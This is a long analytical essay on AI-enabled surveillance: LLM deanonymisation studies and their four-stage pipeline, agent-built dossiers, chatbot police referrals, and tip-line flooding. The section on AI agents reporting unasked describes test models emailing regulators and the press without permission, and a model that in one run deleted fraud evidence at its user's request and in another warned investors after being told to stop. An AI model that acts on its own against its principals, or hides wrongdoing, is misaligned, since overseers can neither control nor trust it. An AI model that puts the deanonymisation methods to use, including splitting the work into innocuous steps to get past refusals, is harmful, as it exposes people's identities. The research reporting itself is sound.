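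The price of $0.10 is realistic only for small models. Google charged that much in 2025 for text input to its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model. The Insider compares prices of $4.40 for Chinese models and $25 for American ones. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether a person or an AI had written a document, and explained its verdict, for $27 per 1,000 documents averaging 751 words each.

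| Basis of the estimate | Price | Cost per day for 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, reading only | $0.10 per million tokens | $15,000 |
| Chinese model | $4.40 per million tokens | $660,000 |
| American model | $25 per million tokens | $3.75 million |
| Leading model that explains each verdict | $27 per 1,000 documents | about $4 million |

The costs in the two middle rows are probably too high for a system that mainly reads, because providers usually charge several times more for text a model writes than for text it reads, and the prices in The Insider appear to be for written text. A government could also use a small model to read everything and pass 1 per cent to a leading one, which would cost about $55,000 a day.

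The sum leaves out the most difficult parts, which are obtaining the messages and storing them. A government cannot read properly encrypted messages without access to somebody's device. Russia has already paid for much of the collection and storage through SORM, the FSB's interception system, which records calls and texts and keeps the data for years. Software now transcribes the calls.

Handling the model's errors would cost more than the tokens. If it wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, it would produce 100,000 mistaken alerts a day. An officer who spent an hour on each could check eight in a shift, so the agency would need 12,500 officers for these alerts alone. The calculation supports Ball's view that reading is no longer the obstacle, but checking still is.

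### How a model finds the person behind an account

Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a real person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, February 2026) was the first large test of whether language models could do this from ordinary posts.

The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They used a model to summarise each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent, a language model that can search the web and decide what to look up next, then tried to name each person. It named 226 people correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for almost all the others. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was therefore 90 per cent. Each attempt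 cost between $1 and $4.

An error rate of 10 per cent is tolerable if a detective checks each name, but not if a crowd acts on the names unchecked. Someone who ran the agent on 10,000 similar accounts and published every answer would correctly expose about 6,700 people and accuse about 740 others of writing things they had not written.

The researchers also tried the agent on people whose identities had been concealed. Anthropic, an AI company, had published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research. It named nine correctly and two wrongly. These counts depend on the researchers' own checks, because they had no list of the true names.

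### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

An agent's web searches are hard to study because search engines' ranking methods are hidden. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that compares two fixed collections of profiles in four stages.

Suppose an anonymous forum user has mentioned over several years that she keeps bees, trained as a nurse in Leeds and moved to Lisbon.

1. **Extract.** A model reads her posts and writes a short summary of the facts that might identify her.
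2. **Search.** Software turns the summary into a list of numbers, much as face recognition does with a face, so that similar summaries have similar numbers. It then picks the named profiles that come closest.
3. **Reason.** A model reads this shortlist. It might reject a beekeeping nurse who never left Leeds and choose one who now works at a Lisbon clinic, or it might decide that nobody fits.
4. **Calibrate.** The system gives its choice a confidence score, and the operator decides how high the score must be before accepting a name.

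The researchers gave this system 987 LinkedIn profiles and asked it to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. For comparison, they adapted a 2008 method by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov that matched supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings to public ratings on IMDb.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted 2008 method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
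| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99 per cent precision, the full system found about 445 of the 987 people, while the older method found one. Most of the gain came from the third stage, in which a model compares the evidence for each candidate.

The comparison is partly unfair to the older method, which Narayanan and Shmatikov designed for tables of ratings. To use it, the researchers had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as a city or a programming language. In a test closer to the method's original purpose, they split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two halves and tried to match the halves. At 99 per cent precision, the new system matched 2.8 per cent and the older one matched none.

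The film test also showed that people who mentioned more films were easier to identify. At 90 per cent precision, the system matched 3.1 per cent of people who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

A larger pool of accounts gives people only limited protection from being identified. When the number of Hacker News accounts in the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68 to 55 per cent. Lermen and colleagues project about 45 per cent for a million accounts, although nobody has tested a pool that large.

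### Why the test profiles were easier than real ones

To have correct answers to score against, Lermen and colleagues used people who had linked to their LinkedIn page from their Hacker News profile. These people had little interest in hiding and had probably written freely about their jobs and cities. A dissident who invents a home town, never mentions work and changes accounts every few months would leave far less for the first stage to extract. The researchers accept that their recall figures may be too high for this reason, but they expect precision to be similar for people who reveal less, because a well-calibrated system should decline to guess when it has little evidence.

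In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran a similar attack on all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, which also covers office workers and creative professionals, and verified 43 identifications, or 3.4 per cent. Their five strongest systems identified 47 to 48 per cent in a test on 822 invented interviews based on people who had discussed themselves publicly on Reddit. The 3.4 per cent figure is a minimum, since some correct guesses may have been impossible to verify, but it is the better guide to the risk for ordinary people who say a little about their work.

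### When most targets have no match

Every person in the main Hacker News test was somewhere in the pool. Many real users would not be, because they have no LinkedIn page or public biography to match. Lermen and colleagues express the effect as a formula:

precision = (π × TPR) ÷ (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Among these, TPR is the share the system names correctly, and FMR is the share it names wrongly. Among targets without a match, FPIR is the share to whom the system gives a name anyway.

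Suppose TPR is 45 per cent and the other two rates are both 0.5 per cent. An operator who runs the system on 100,000 accounts gets these results:

| Share of accounts with a match | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1% | 450 | 500 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 500 | 8% |

The system makes the same 500 mistakes each time, and only the number of people it could find changes. The drought town's tip line would have a similar problem if hardly anyone broke the watering ban.

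An operator can respond by accepting only the most confident answers. Using Reddit accounts split by date, Lermen and colleagues calculated that such a system could still find about 9 per cent of matchable people, with 90 per cent of its identifications correct, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. They offer this as a conjecture, and the evidence for it is thin. Among 100 million accounts, 10,000 would have a match and the system would find 900 of them. To remain 90 per cent correct, it could make at most 100 mistakes, or one per million accounts. The researchers tested only 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the system made no mistakes on those, its true error rate could still be about one in 1,700, which would produce some 60,000 wrong names alongside the 900 correct ones.

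This limits a government that wants to unmask everyone on a large platform. It matters less to an employer who wants to know which of 200 employees wrote a hostile anonymous review, since one of them almost certainly wrote it and the company already has samples of their writing. The same reasoning applies to whistle-blowers and anonymous accusers. Hong Kong's police promise not to collect the personal data of people who send tips, but a long tip in the sender's own words contains clues to who wrote it.

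### Naming a writer from one text

Later experiments needed even less material. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished draft to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper reports that a friend got the same answer on his own computer, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) repeated the test with a passage from a book by one of its journalists and again got the right name. However, the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names. *claude knows who you are*, a post by a much less famous blogger, reports a similar success.

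Desai and colleagues followed up these anecdotes with a large experiment. Academics review one another's papers anonymously, and one of the researchers had access to 15,136 unpublished reviews because he had helped to run ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2020. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55 per cent of them, without web access or a list of candidates. It cannot have memorised unpublished reviews, so it must have recognised the reviewers' style and interests from their other writing.

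The model's confidence also helped show which of its guesses were right. On recent public texts, it was right 87 per cent of the time when its stated confidence was 25 per cent or more, as it was for about a quarter of its answers. Someone trying to identify authors could therefore discard the doubtful answers and trust most of the rest.

On Reddit the model identified the username behind 31 per cent of recent comments, and 69 per cent when the writer had posted more than 500 times in a year. Claude Opus 5.5, less than two months older, had identified 17 per cent overall. The success rate varied by topic, from 79 per cent in a forum on the programming language C++ to 13 per cent in one on anthropology. A username is a pseudonym, so these answers expose a person only if somebody can link the account to a name. But an investigator could use them to connect an unsigned text found elsewhere to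 years of posts, which is the material Lermen's system needs.

Little-known people were much harder to identify. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92 per cent of stories by people it rated as very familiar, but of none of the 91 stories by people unfamiliar to it. This method mainly endangers journalists, academics and prolific posters. People who have published almost nothing are more at risk from details they let slip about their lives.

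### From a name to a dossier

Once an investigator has a person's name, an AI agent can collect more information about that person. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that writes a report on a person using only sources that anyone can query online. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 gives many of the study's figures in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026).

Three professional investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators scored 55 per cent after about four hours, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78 per cent for $70. The sample was small, and the investigators could not use their usual interviews and visits.

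The agent also wrote full dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at roughly $100 each. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. One learned that the agent had found evidence of an affair he thought he had hidden. Another learned that it had worked out his home address, which he had never published.

But 97 per cent of the volunteers found at least one mistake. The agent decided that a Facebook account a family had made for its cat belonged to a volunteer's sister, and it wrongly accused someone else of exaggerating their achievements. The volunteers judged that 13 per cent of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm. A reader who has confirmed many of the facts in a dossier is likely to believe the rest, including any that are false.

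At this price, an agency could order dossiers on all of the roughly 5,000 people listed by Canary Mission for about $500,000. The American analysts who worked from the site in 2025 wrote fewer than 250 reports. Dossiers would give such an office much more information to pass on, along with more errors that each division could assume another had caught.

### Defences and refusals

Removing names from a text gives only limited protection against identification. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that their systems could identify, and at least one system still identified 85 per cent. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) found that programs that rewrite what users type to a chatbot made a negligible difference. Desai and colleagues found that having an AI paraphrase a text only partly protected its author,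 because the content still gave clues. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

AI companies can train their models to refuse to identify people, but users can easily disguise the work as ordinary tasks, such as summarising posts and comparing two biographies. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies could detect the purpose from these separate tasks. Models can also identify people unintentionally. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 analysis tasks that did not ask who anyone was, and it still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

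Wen and Li found that instructing the model to protect privacy cut correct identifications from 75 to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search, and whoever runs the system may be able to read the search record. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT similarly outlined a method for classifying people's politics from their posts but declined to write the program.

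Neither Lermen's team nor Paleka's released its system. One of Lermen's co-authors told wjamesau, in *Warning*, that the team had published the findings largely to raise awareness, because existing models already had the basic abilities.

### What governments are known to do

Researchers have shown what these models can do, but most evidence of how governments use them comes from officials, vendors, leaks and the companies that develop the models.

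The US State Department began a programme called "Catch and Revoke" in March 2025. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* cites an Axios report that the department planned to use AI to help review the social media of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of sympathy with Hamas. The court ruling of September 2025 describes a different process for student protesters, which started mostly from Canary Mission's list. AI may have played a larger part in visa decisions that never reached that trial, but the public record doesn't show how many people it flagged or how often it was wrong.

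Some of the best evidence about China comes from data exposed by accident. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported that a security researcher had found an unprotected database on a server belonging to the Chinese company Baidu. It contained 133,000 examples of text for a language model to sort, with instructions to give the highest priority to sensitive political, social and military topics. One example was a complaint about police officers who extorted money from businesses. The database is stronger evidence than a sales brochure because its makers did not intend to publish it, but it does not identify the agency that used the system.

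OpenAI's threat reports give only a partial view because they describe misuse of its own models. In February 2025 the company described accounts, probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales pitches for a monitoring tool. The operators claimed in the pitches that the tool gathered posts about protests in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese authorities. OpenAI had no other evidence of this. In October 2025 it described a user who had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs and other people whom the police considered high-risk. The proposal is evidence of intent but does not show that a working system existed.

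In a case from February 2026, OpenAI blocked a user who had tried to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. According to The Insider, the investigation exposed a network with thousands of automated accounts and hundreds of employees. The case shows that such work still takes a lot of labour, which fits Pei's argument that Chinese control depends on organisation and staff.

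The clearest failure was in Russia, where the FSB's Second Service, which deals with political offences, ordered a system called Pauk ("Spider") from a company in Kazan. It was supposed to read Russian and foreign news, pick out activists and forecast protests. The Insider reports that the developers never produced a stable version. In July the head of Russia's Investigative Committee said AI tools were helping his staff search large volumes of data for "extremists", but an agency's praise for its own software deserves as much caution as a vendor's.

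### Undercover personas

Police officers have long posed as other people online, and Massive Blue now sells American police forces software that does it for them. 404 Media and *Wired* reported in April 2025 that its product, Overwatch, creates AI characters that exchange messages with suspects. The company's presentation included characters aimed at traffickers and one designed to appeal to radical protesters. In Arizona, Pinal County had agreed to pay $360,000 for the product, while the Yuma County sheriff's office had tried it for $10,000 and did not renew because it did not meet the office's needs. The reporters found no arrests that had resulted from it, which leaves only the company's claims as evidence that it works.

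Research on fraud suggests that such characters are at least cheap. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) had AI agents run romance scams in a simulated online environment. The leading companies' models resisted, and very small models were not capable enough. Medium-sized models that anyone can download ran the scams for less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. A police force could run one of these models on its own computers, so refusals by the leading companies' models would not stop it.

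Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of such characters, which build up a posting history over months and then join the private chat groups where protesters organise. He offers no evidence that any agency does this.

An agency that used AI characters as informants would avoid much of the work the Stasi's informants required, such as the long secret investigation before recruitment and the meetings every few weeks. But the Stasi recruited people whom a group already trusted, while an AI character would have to earn that trust through messages alone. A group could keep it out by admitting only people its members had met in person, though the group would then grow more slowly.

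## AI systems that write, file and sort reports, 2024 to 2026

The police can learn what someone has told a chatbot without using an undercover character, because the company that runs the chatbot has the conversation and can hand it over. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports some of its users to the police on its own initiative. Without being asked, AI agents in simulations have also reported the people they worked for. People can use the same models to write accusations, and authorities can use them to sort the accusations they receive.

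### When ChatGPT conversations reach the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to report a user to the police. Software scans conversations for signs of planned violence, using language models, lists of blocked terms and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Trained staff read the flagged text and the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for closer investigation. If the company concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it tells the police. Users can appeal against a ban, but the company describes no way to contest a police referral.

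In these AI systems the accused supplies the evidence himself, usually believing that nobody else is reading, whereas most earlier systems relied on a second person who had seen or heard something.

Child sexual abuse material has separate rules. American law requires companies to report any they find to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. The number of people involved is smaller, since OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or piece of content.

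Governments also asked OpenAI for data 309 times in the second half of 2025 and 794 times in the following six months. OpenAI released data in 62 of the 75 cases in 2025 where authorities requested the content of conversations, but in only one of the ten cases they presented as emergencies.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 without telling the police. Edelson, a law firm that litigates against OpenAI, wrote in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and some had wanted to call the Canadian police. The firm was relying on reporting by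 *The Wall Street Journal*.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI and threatened quick legislation if it did not change its rules, The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, replied that reviewers in June 2025 had found no "credible and imminent planning". Several months before her letter, the company had made its test for referring accounts more flexible, so that a user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new test, it would have referred the account. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name.

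The company therefore adopted the looser test before the public outcry. Afterwards it added a direct line to the Canadian police, a promise to get better at catching banned users who return, and periodic reviews of how sensitive its automated systems should be.

OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account to police today is hard to assess, because the company made it after learning what the user had done. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many accounts looked as alarming as this one in June 2025. If 1,000 did, a rule that caught this one would have sent police to 999 other people, most of whom would probably never have hurt anyone. If only five did, the case for calling the police would have been very strong.

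British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. According to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026), the central claim is that the company had a duty to warn the police, a duty no court has applied to an AI company. California's highest court placed a similar duty on psychotherapists in the 1970s. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026).

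If a court accepted the claim, the company might have to pay for staying silent but would face little penalty for a mistaken report, so it would report more people on weaker evidence. This is Bergemann's coercion model, with a company in place of the frightened villager. The loss of users who object to being watched would discourage reporting, although most users never learn of a referral.

### Two hundred referrals

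OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The company has hundreds of millions of users, so that is about one referral per million users or fewer. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no number of arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including these details.

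Over nearly two months, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking other people. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, which told the state police. Officers arrested him three days later, on 19 June 2026. They had hurried because the information suggested he meant to kill the boy by 20 June.

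InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting, says police found a rope tied in a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances in the house of a Brazilian man arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to kill his son. The head of the state's cybercrime unit said that everything the platform had reported proved true. A search can confirm who the man is and what he wrote, but not whether he meant it. He denies any intention to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a machine. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag. He faced no charges when the BBC reported the case.

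The lawyer also complained that OpenAI had handed over the man's messages without the chatbot's replies. Without them, a reader may misjudge a message that answers the chatbot's prompt to continue a dark story. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) stressed the need to examine whole conversations.

The case for referrals is clearer in a Florida incident. A 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month and recorded details of the places she went. Asiae's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* says that police arrested him after OpenAI reported him and that he received eight years' probation. The woman may have had no other way of learning about the plan.

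### AI agents that report wrongdoing unasked

OpenAI's staff decide whether to call the police. An AI agent with access to email can send a report without anyone deciding.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour in tests, describes a test in which the model acted as an assistant at an invented pharmaceutical company. Its instructions included "You should act boldly in service of your values". A simulated user asked a simple, loosely related question. While looking through the files, the model found a plan to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. Before the user could step in, it emailed two federal health authorities and copied in the financial regulator and the news organisation ProPublica.

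The system card also reports that a classifier found 58 conversations, out of 414 tested, in which the model took surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. The actions varied, so 58 is not a count of whistle-blowing cases. Earlier Claude models scored 42 and 45 on the same measure.

Later in 2025 Anthropic studied whistle-blowing by several companies' models with Petri, a tool in which one AI system tests another in simulated situations. Each model had a routine task in a fictional organisation, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and evidence of wrongdoing lay deep in the files. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, models reported less often if their instructions gave them less freedom to act, if the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing, or if the wrongdoing was less serious. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average whistle-blowing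 score, about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 had the lowest, about 0.25, and its score fell below 0.05 without the instruction to act freely.

Some models also tried to report conduct that the researchers had made explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. The researchers suggest that the models were following a familiar story pattern instead of judging harm. In fiction, a secret memo found by an employee usually leads to a scandal, whatever the memo is about.

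In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 control of a laptop that belonged to Marcus, an invented founder who was closing his company. The files showed that Marcus had paid $35,000 to his own account and concealed the payment in his notice to investors. In one run the model sent the notice and later deleted the payment from the records at his request. In another it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence and passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop acting, but it warned the investors while he was away.

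The same model therefore covered up a fraud in one run and exposed it in another, and an employer could not have predicted which it would do. The runs do not show how often such failures would occur in an office, because the researchers had searched deliberately for them.

### For and against reporting by AI

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues in favour of AI whistleblowing. AI systems that work inside companies read files and messages that outsiders never see. Developers could probably train them to investigate further and to match the strength of a report to the evidence, though nobody has seriously tried this yet. The article notes that human whistle-blowers are an imperfect alternative. Bergemann and Aven's finding that close-knit groups are less likely to report their own members supports this, since a program has no such ties.

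Delegating tasks to AI may also lead to more misconduct to report. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, describes earlier experiments in which people more readily asked a machine than a human to cheat for profit, and the machines complied more often. The researchers then tested whether outside observers could limit the harm. Participants instructed a human or an AI agent that reported dice rolls, and inflated reports could cost a charity money.

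Anthropic has argued against letting current models file reports on their own initiative, because the models often have limited or skewed information about a situation and misinterpret it, and because a mistaken report can leak private information. For example, an assistant may have access to a draft budget but not to the phone call in which the finance director corrected it.

Somebody could also plant evidence for an AI agent to find. The man who hid a communist leaflet in his rival's sofa in 1935 still had to telephone the Gestapo himself. With an agent that reports on its own initiative, someone could now leave a forged memo in a shared folder and never make an accusation. Muscovite law tried to deter false accusers with penalties, but penalties cannot deter a program, and its developer, its owner and the person who wrote its instructions could each blame the others for a false report.

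The strongest objection to letting AI agents report suspected fraud to regulators is the number of false reports they would make. Suppose that agents read the files of a million companies, 1,000 of which hide a serious fraud, and that they report 90% of the frauds and wrongly report 1% of the honest companies. Regulators would receive 900 correct reports and about 10,000 mistaken ones. For now, it would be better for the agent to refuse the task and tell someone inside the organisation, although this fails if that person is involved in the fraud.

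### Machine-written complaints and flooded tip lines

Language models make accusations cheap to write. A 300-word complaint is about 400 tokens, so at $25 per million tokens, 10,000 complaints cost about $100. When Russian Telegram channels post a template for followers to copy, officials can easily spot the copies, but a model can word each complaint differently and add details from the target's posts.

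The best-known floods of false reports did not require AI. In May 2024 the state auditor of Utah opened an online form for complaints under a new law that restricted which toilets and changing rooms transgender people could use in public buildings. Activists filled it with hoaxes to protect people from real complaints. The Associated Press reported that more than 10,000 submissions arrived in about a week and that the auditor, John Dougall, thought none looked legitimate. Three years earlier, opponents of a Texas abortion law had written a script that automatically sent invented tips to an anti-abortion group's website.

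The effects of machine-written reports are clearer in software security. The volunteers who maintain curl, a program that transfers data between computers, paid people who found security flaws in it. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated rubbish and that only about one in 20 described a real flaw. Each report could occupy three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. But AI also helped honest reporters, and in autumn 2025 one researcher used AI tools to send the project a long list of genuine faults.

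These reports did not accuse people, but the mechanism is the same. Writing a plausible report had come to take almost no effort, while checking one still took an expert's time. The reward made the problem worse, as it does in the drought town.

Officials can also use the models to write about the people they watch. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the user linked to Chinese law enforcement whom OpenAI blocked that month also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against opponents at home and abroad.

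### What a flood does to the authority and the accused

Suppose an authority receives 1,000 sincere tips a month, 400 of them correct, and has enough staff to check 1,000. Somebody then sends 9,000 convincing fakes, each naming a different innocent person. If the staff can't tell the fakes from the sincere tips, they check one tip in ten.

| | Offenders punished | Innocent people punished |
|---|---|---|
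| Authority that checks, before the flood | 400 | 0 |
| Authority that checks, after the flood | about 40 | 0 |
| Authority that punishes without checking, before the flood | 400 | 600 |
| Authority that punishes without checking, after the flood | 400 | 9,600 |

Fake reports make an authority that checks them nearly useless, and an offender could send them for this purpose. Innocent people suffer only a visit from such an authority, but one that punishes without checking ruins thousands of them. Most employers in the Kirk campaign fell between these two, and even a careful check could come too late to prevent harm, as it did for Cindy Rehberg, the associate principal in Wisconsin.

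An authority could defend itself against floods of reports by demanding a verified name, a fee or a video call. Each of these discourages pranksters, but also honest people who fear revenge. The authority could also accept reports only from people it has vetted, as the Iranian police do with the users of Nazer. Floods may therefore push authorities from open tip lines towards a smaller circle of regular informants.

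### Sorting reports and people by machine

A government with too many reports to read or people to watch can have software choose whom to examine. The result depends mostly on the base rate, the share of the population that the government is looking for.

In a population of 10 million that includes 10,000 real targets, a system with a recall of 90 per cent flags 9,000 of the targets. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990,000 people, it adds 99,900 false alarms. Its precision is then 9,000 out of 108,900, or about 8 per cent. If each flag took one officer a day to check, checking them all would keep nearly 500 officers busy for a year, and they would spend more than nine-tenths of their time on innocent people.

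| System | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate of 1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| False alarm rate of 0.01% | 9,000 | 999 | 90% |
| Two independent tests, each with a rate of 1% | 8,100 | 999 | 89% |

The last row shows the value of a second check, which works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A joke that fools the software may also fool a second program that reads the same sentence, or a tired reviewer who sees nothing else. In Robert Williams's case in Detroit, checking where he was on the day of the theft would have been an independent test, whereas the security contractor had seen only the same video as the software.

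Sorting tips gives higher precision than scanning a population with the same error rates, because somebody has already singled out the person. If 1,000 of 10,000 tips are correct, software that passes on 90 per cent of correct tips and 1 per cent of wrong ones forwards 900 correct tips and 90 wrong ones, a precision of 91 per cent. But a false alarm rate of 1 per cent is much harder to reach with tips, because the software has only the accuser's text to assess, and a careful lie can look exactly like the truth. Anyone with a language model can also try different wordings until one scores well.

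American agencies already use AI to sort tips from the public. The Justice Department's inventory of its AI systems includes one at the FBI that scores tips so that staff read the most urgent first. Human triage had failed in January 2018, when a caller warned the FBI's tip line about Nikolas Cruz and nobody forwarded the warning to the local office. Forty days later, Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. A newer system uses tools from the software company Palantir to summarise, translate and prioritise tips that the public sends to the immigration enforcement agency. The Department of Homeland Security listed it in an inventory published in January 2026, and *Wired* reported on it at the time.

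Neither inventory entry gives an error rate. If software only changes the order in which people read tips, a mistake delays a tip. But where tips arrive faster than staff can read them, staff will probably never reach the bottom of the queue, and a tip placed there by mistake will go unread. Even the FSB, which judged nine calls in ten to be of no operational interest, presumably had someone listen to them. Summaries add another risk, because an officer may act on one without reading the original tip, much as officers answering 911 calls rely on what the dispatcher typed.

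### Protecting the people who report

Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel showed in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) why an authority can silence informants by acting on every strong report and ignoring every weak one, even though this seems the best way to sort reports.

A factory owner who breaks safety rules might tell a machinist who knows about it that the machinist will lose his job if an inspector ever appears. The inspector visits only when somebody complains, so if the machinist stays silent, no inspector comes and the owner never has to carry out the threat. The inspector, who has received no complaints, may conclude that the factory is safe.

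Now suppose the inspector visits only 60 per cent of the factories with a complaint and 20 per cent of those without one. If a quarter of the factories produce complaints, half of his visits follow a complaint and half do not, so the owner can no longer tell from a visit that the machinist talked. If the owner dismisses him anyway, he may lose a skilled worker who kept quiet. If he doesn't, the machinist has no reason to fear the threat. The inspector therefore has to visit some factories with weak reports or no reports, and skip some with strong ones.

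The drawback is that the inspector sometimes inspects safe factories and leaves dangerous ones alone. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show how an authority can learn from reports it cannot verify. Few complaints may mean little wrongdoing or a lot of fear. If complaints rise after the inspector starts making random visits, fear was keeping people quiet.

A later experiment supports the idea. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by telephone. For some workers, the software recorded a random share of answers as complaints whatever the worker had said, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had complained. Reports of physical and sexual harassment rose to nearly four times the level under direct questioning. The survey did not lead to investigations of named managers, so it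 tested this protection more than the policy of acting on weak reports.

AI could strengthen this protection. If software makes it easier to pick factories for inspection from accounts or accident records, inspectors can make more visits that no complaint prompted, and every inspected owner has to consider that a computer chose him. A flood of fake reports has a similar effect, since one accusation among thousands doesn't reveal who made it.

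Other uses of AI make informants easier to identify. If an authority uses software to rank tips and always sends officers to the top one, its actions are predictable, and the accused can infer that somebody close to him wrote a convincing report. If he obtains the text, he can use a language model to compare it with his employees' writing. An agency could pass on a machine-written summary instead, but Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing only partly protects an author. The facts reported may also narrow the suspects to the two people who attended a meeting.

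An AI agent that reports its employer has no job to lose, but the employer can still retaliate by replacing it with a model that doesn't report. This gives developers a commercial reason to sell such models. The employer may also not know that a machine sent the report. It will then look for a human culprit, and an employee may lose his job over a report he didn't make.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's remedy also depends on how much harm an unfounded investigation does. An innocent factory owner loses a morning to a random inspection, but the farmer in Espírito Santo lost 54 days. No authority could decently impose that on people chosen partly by chance to hide who had made a report.
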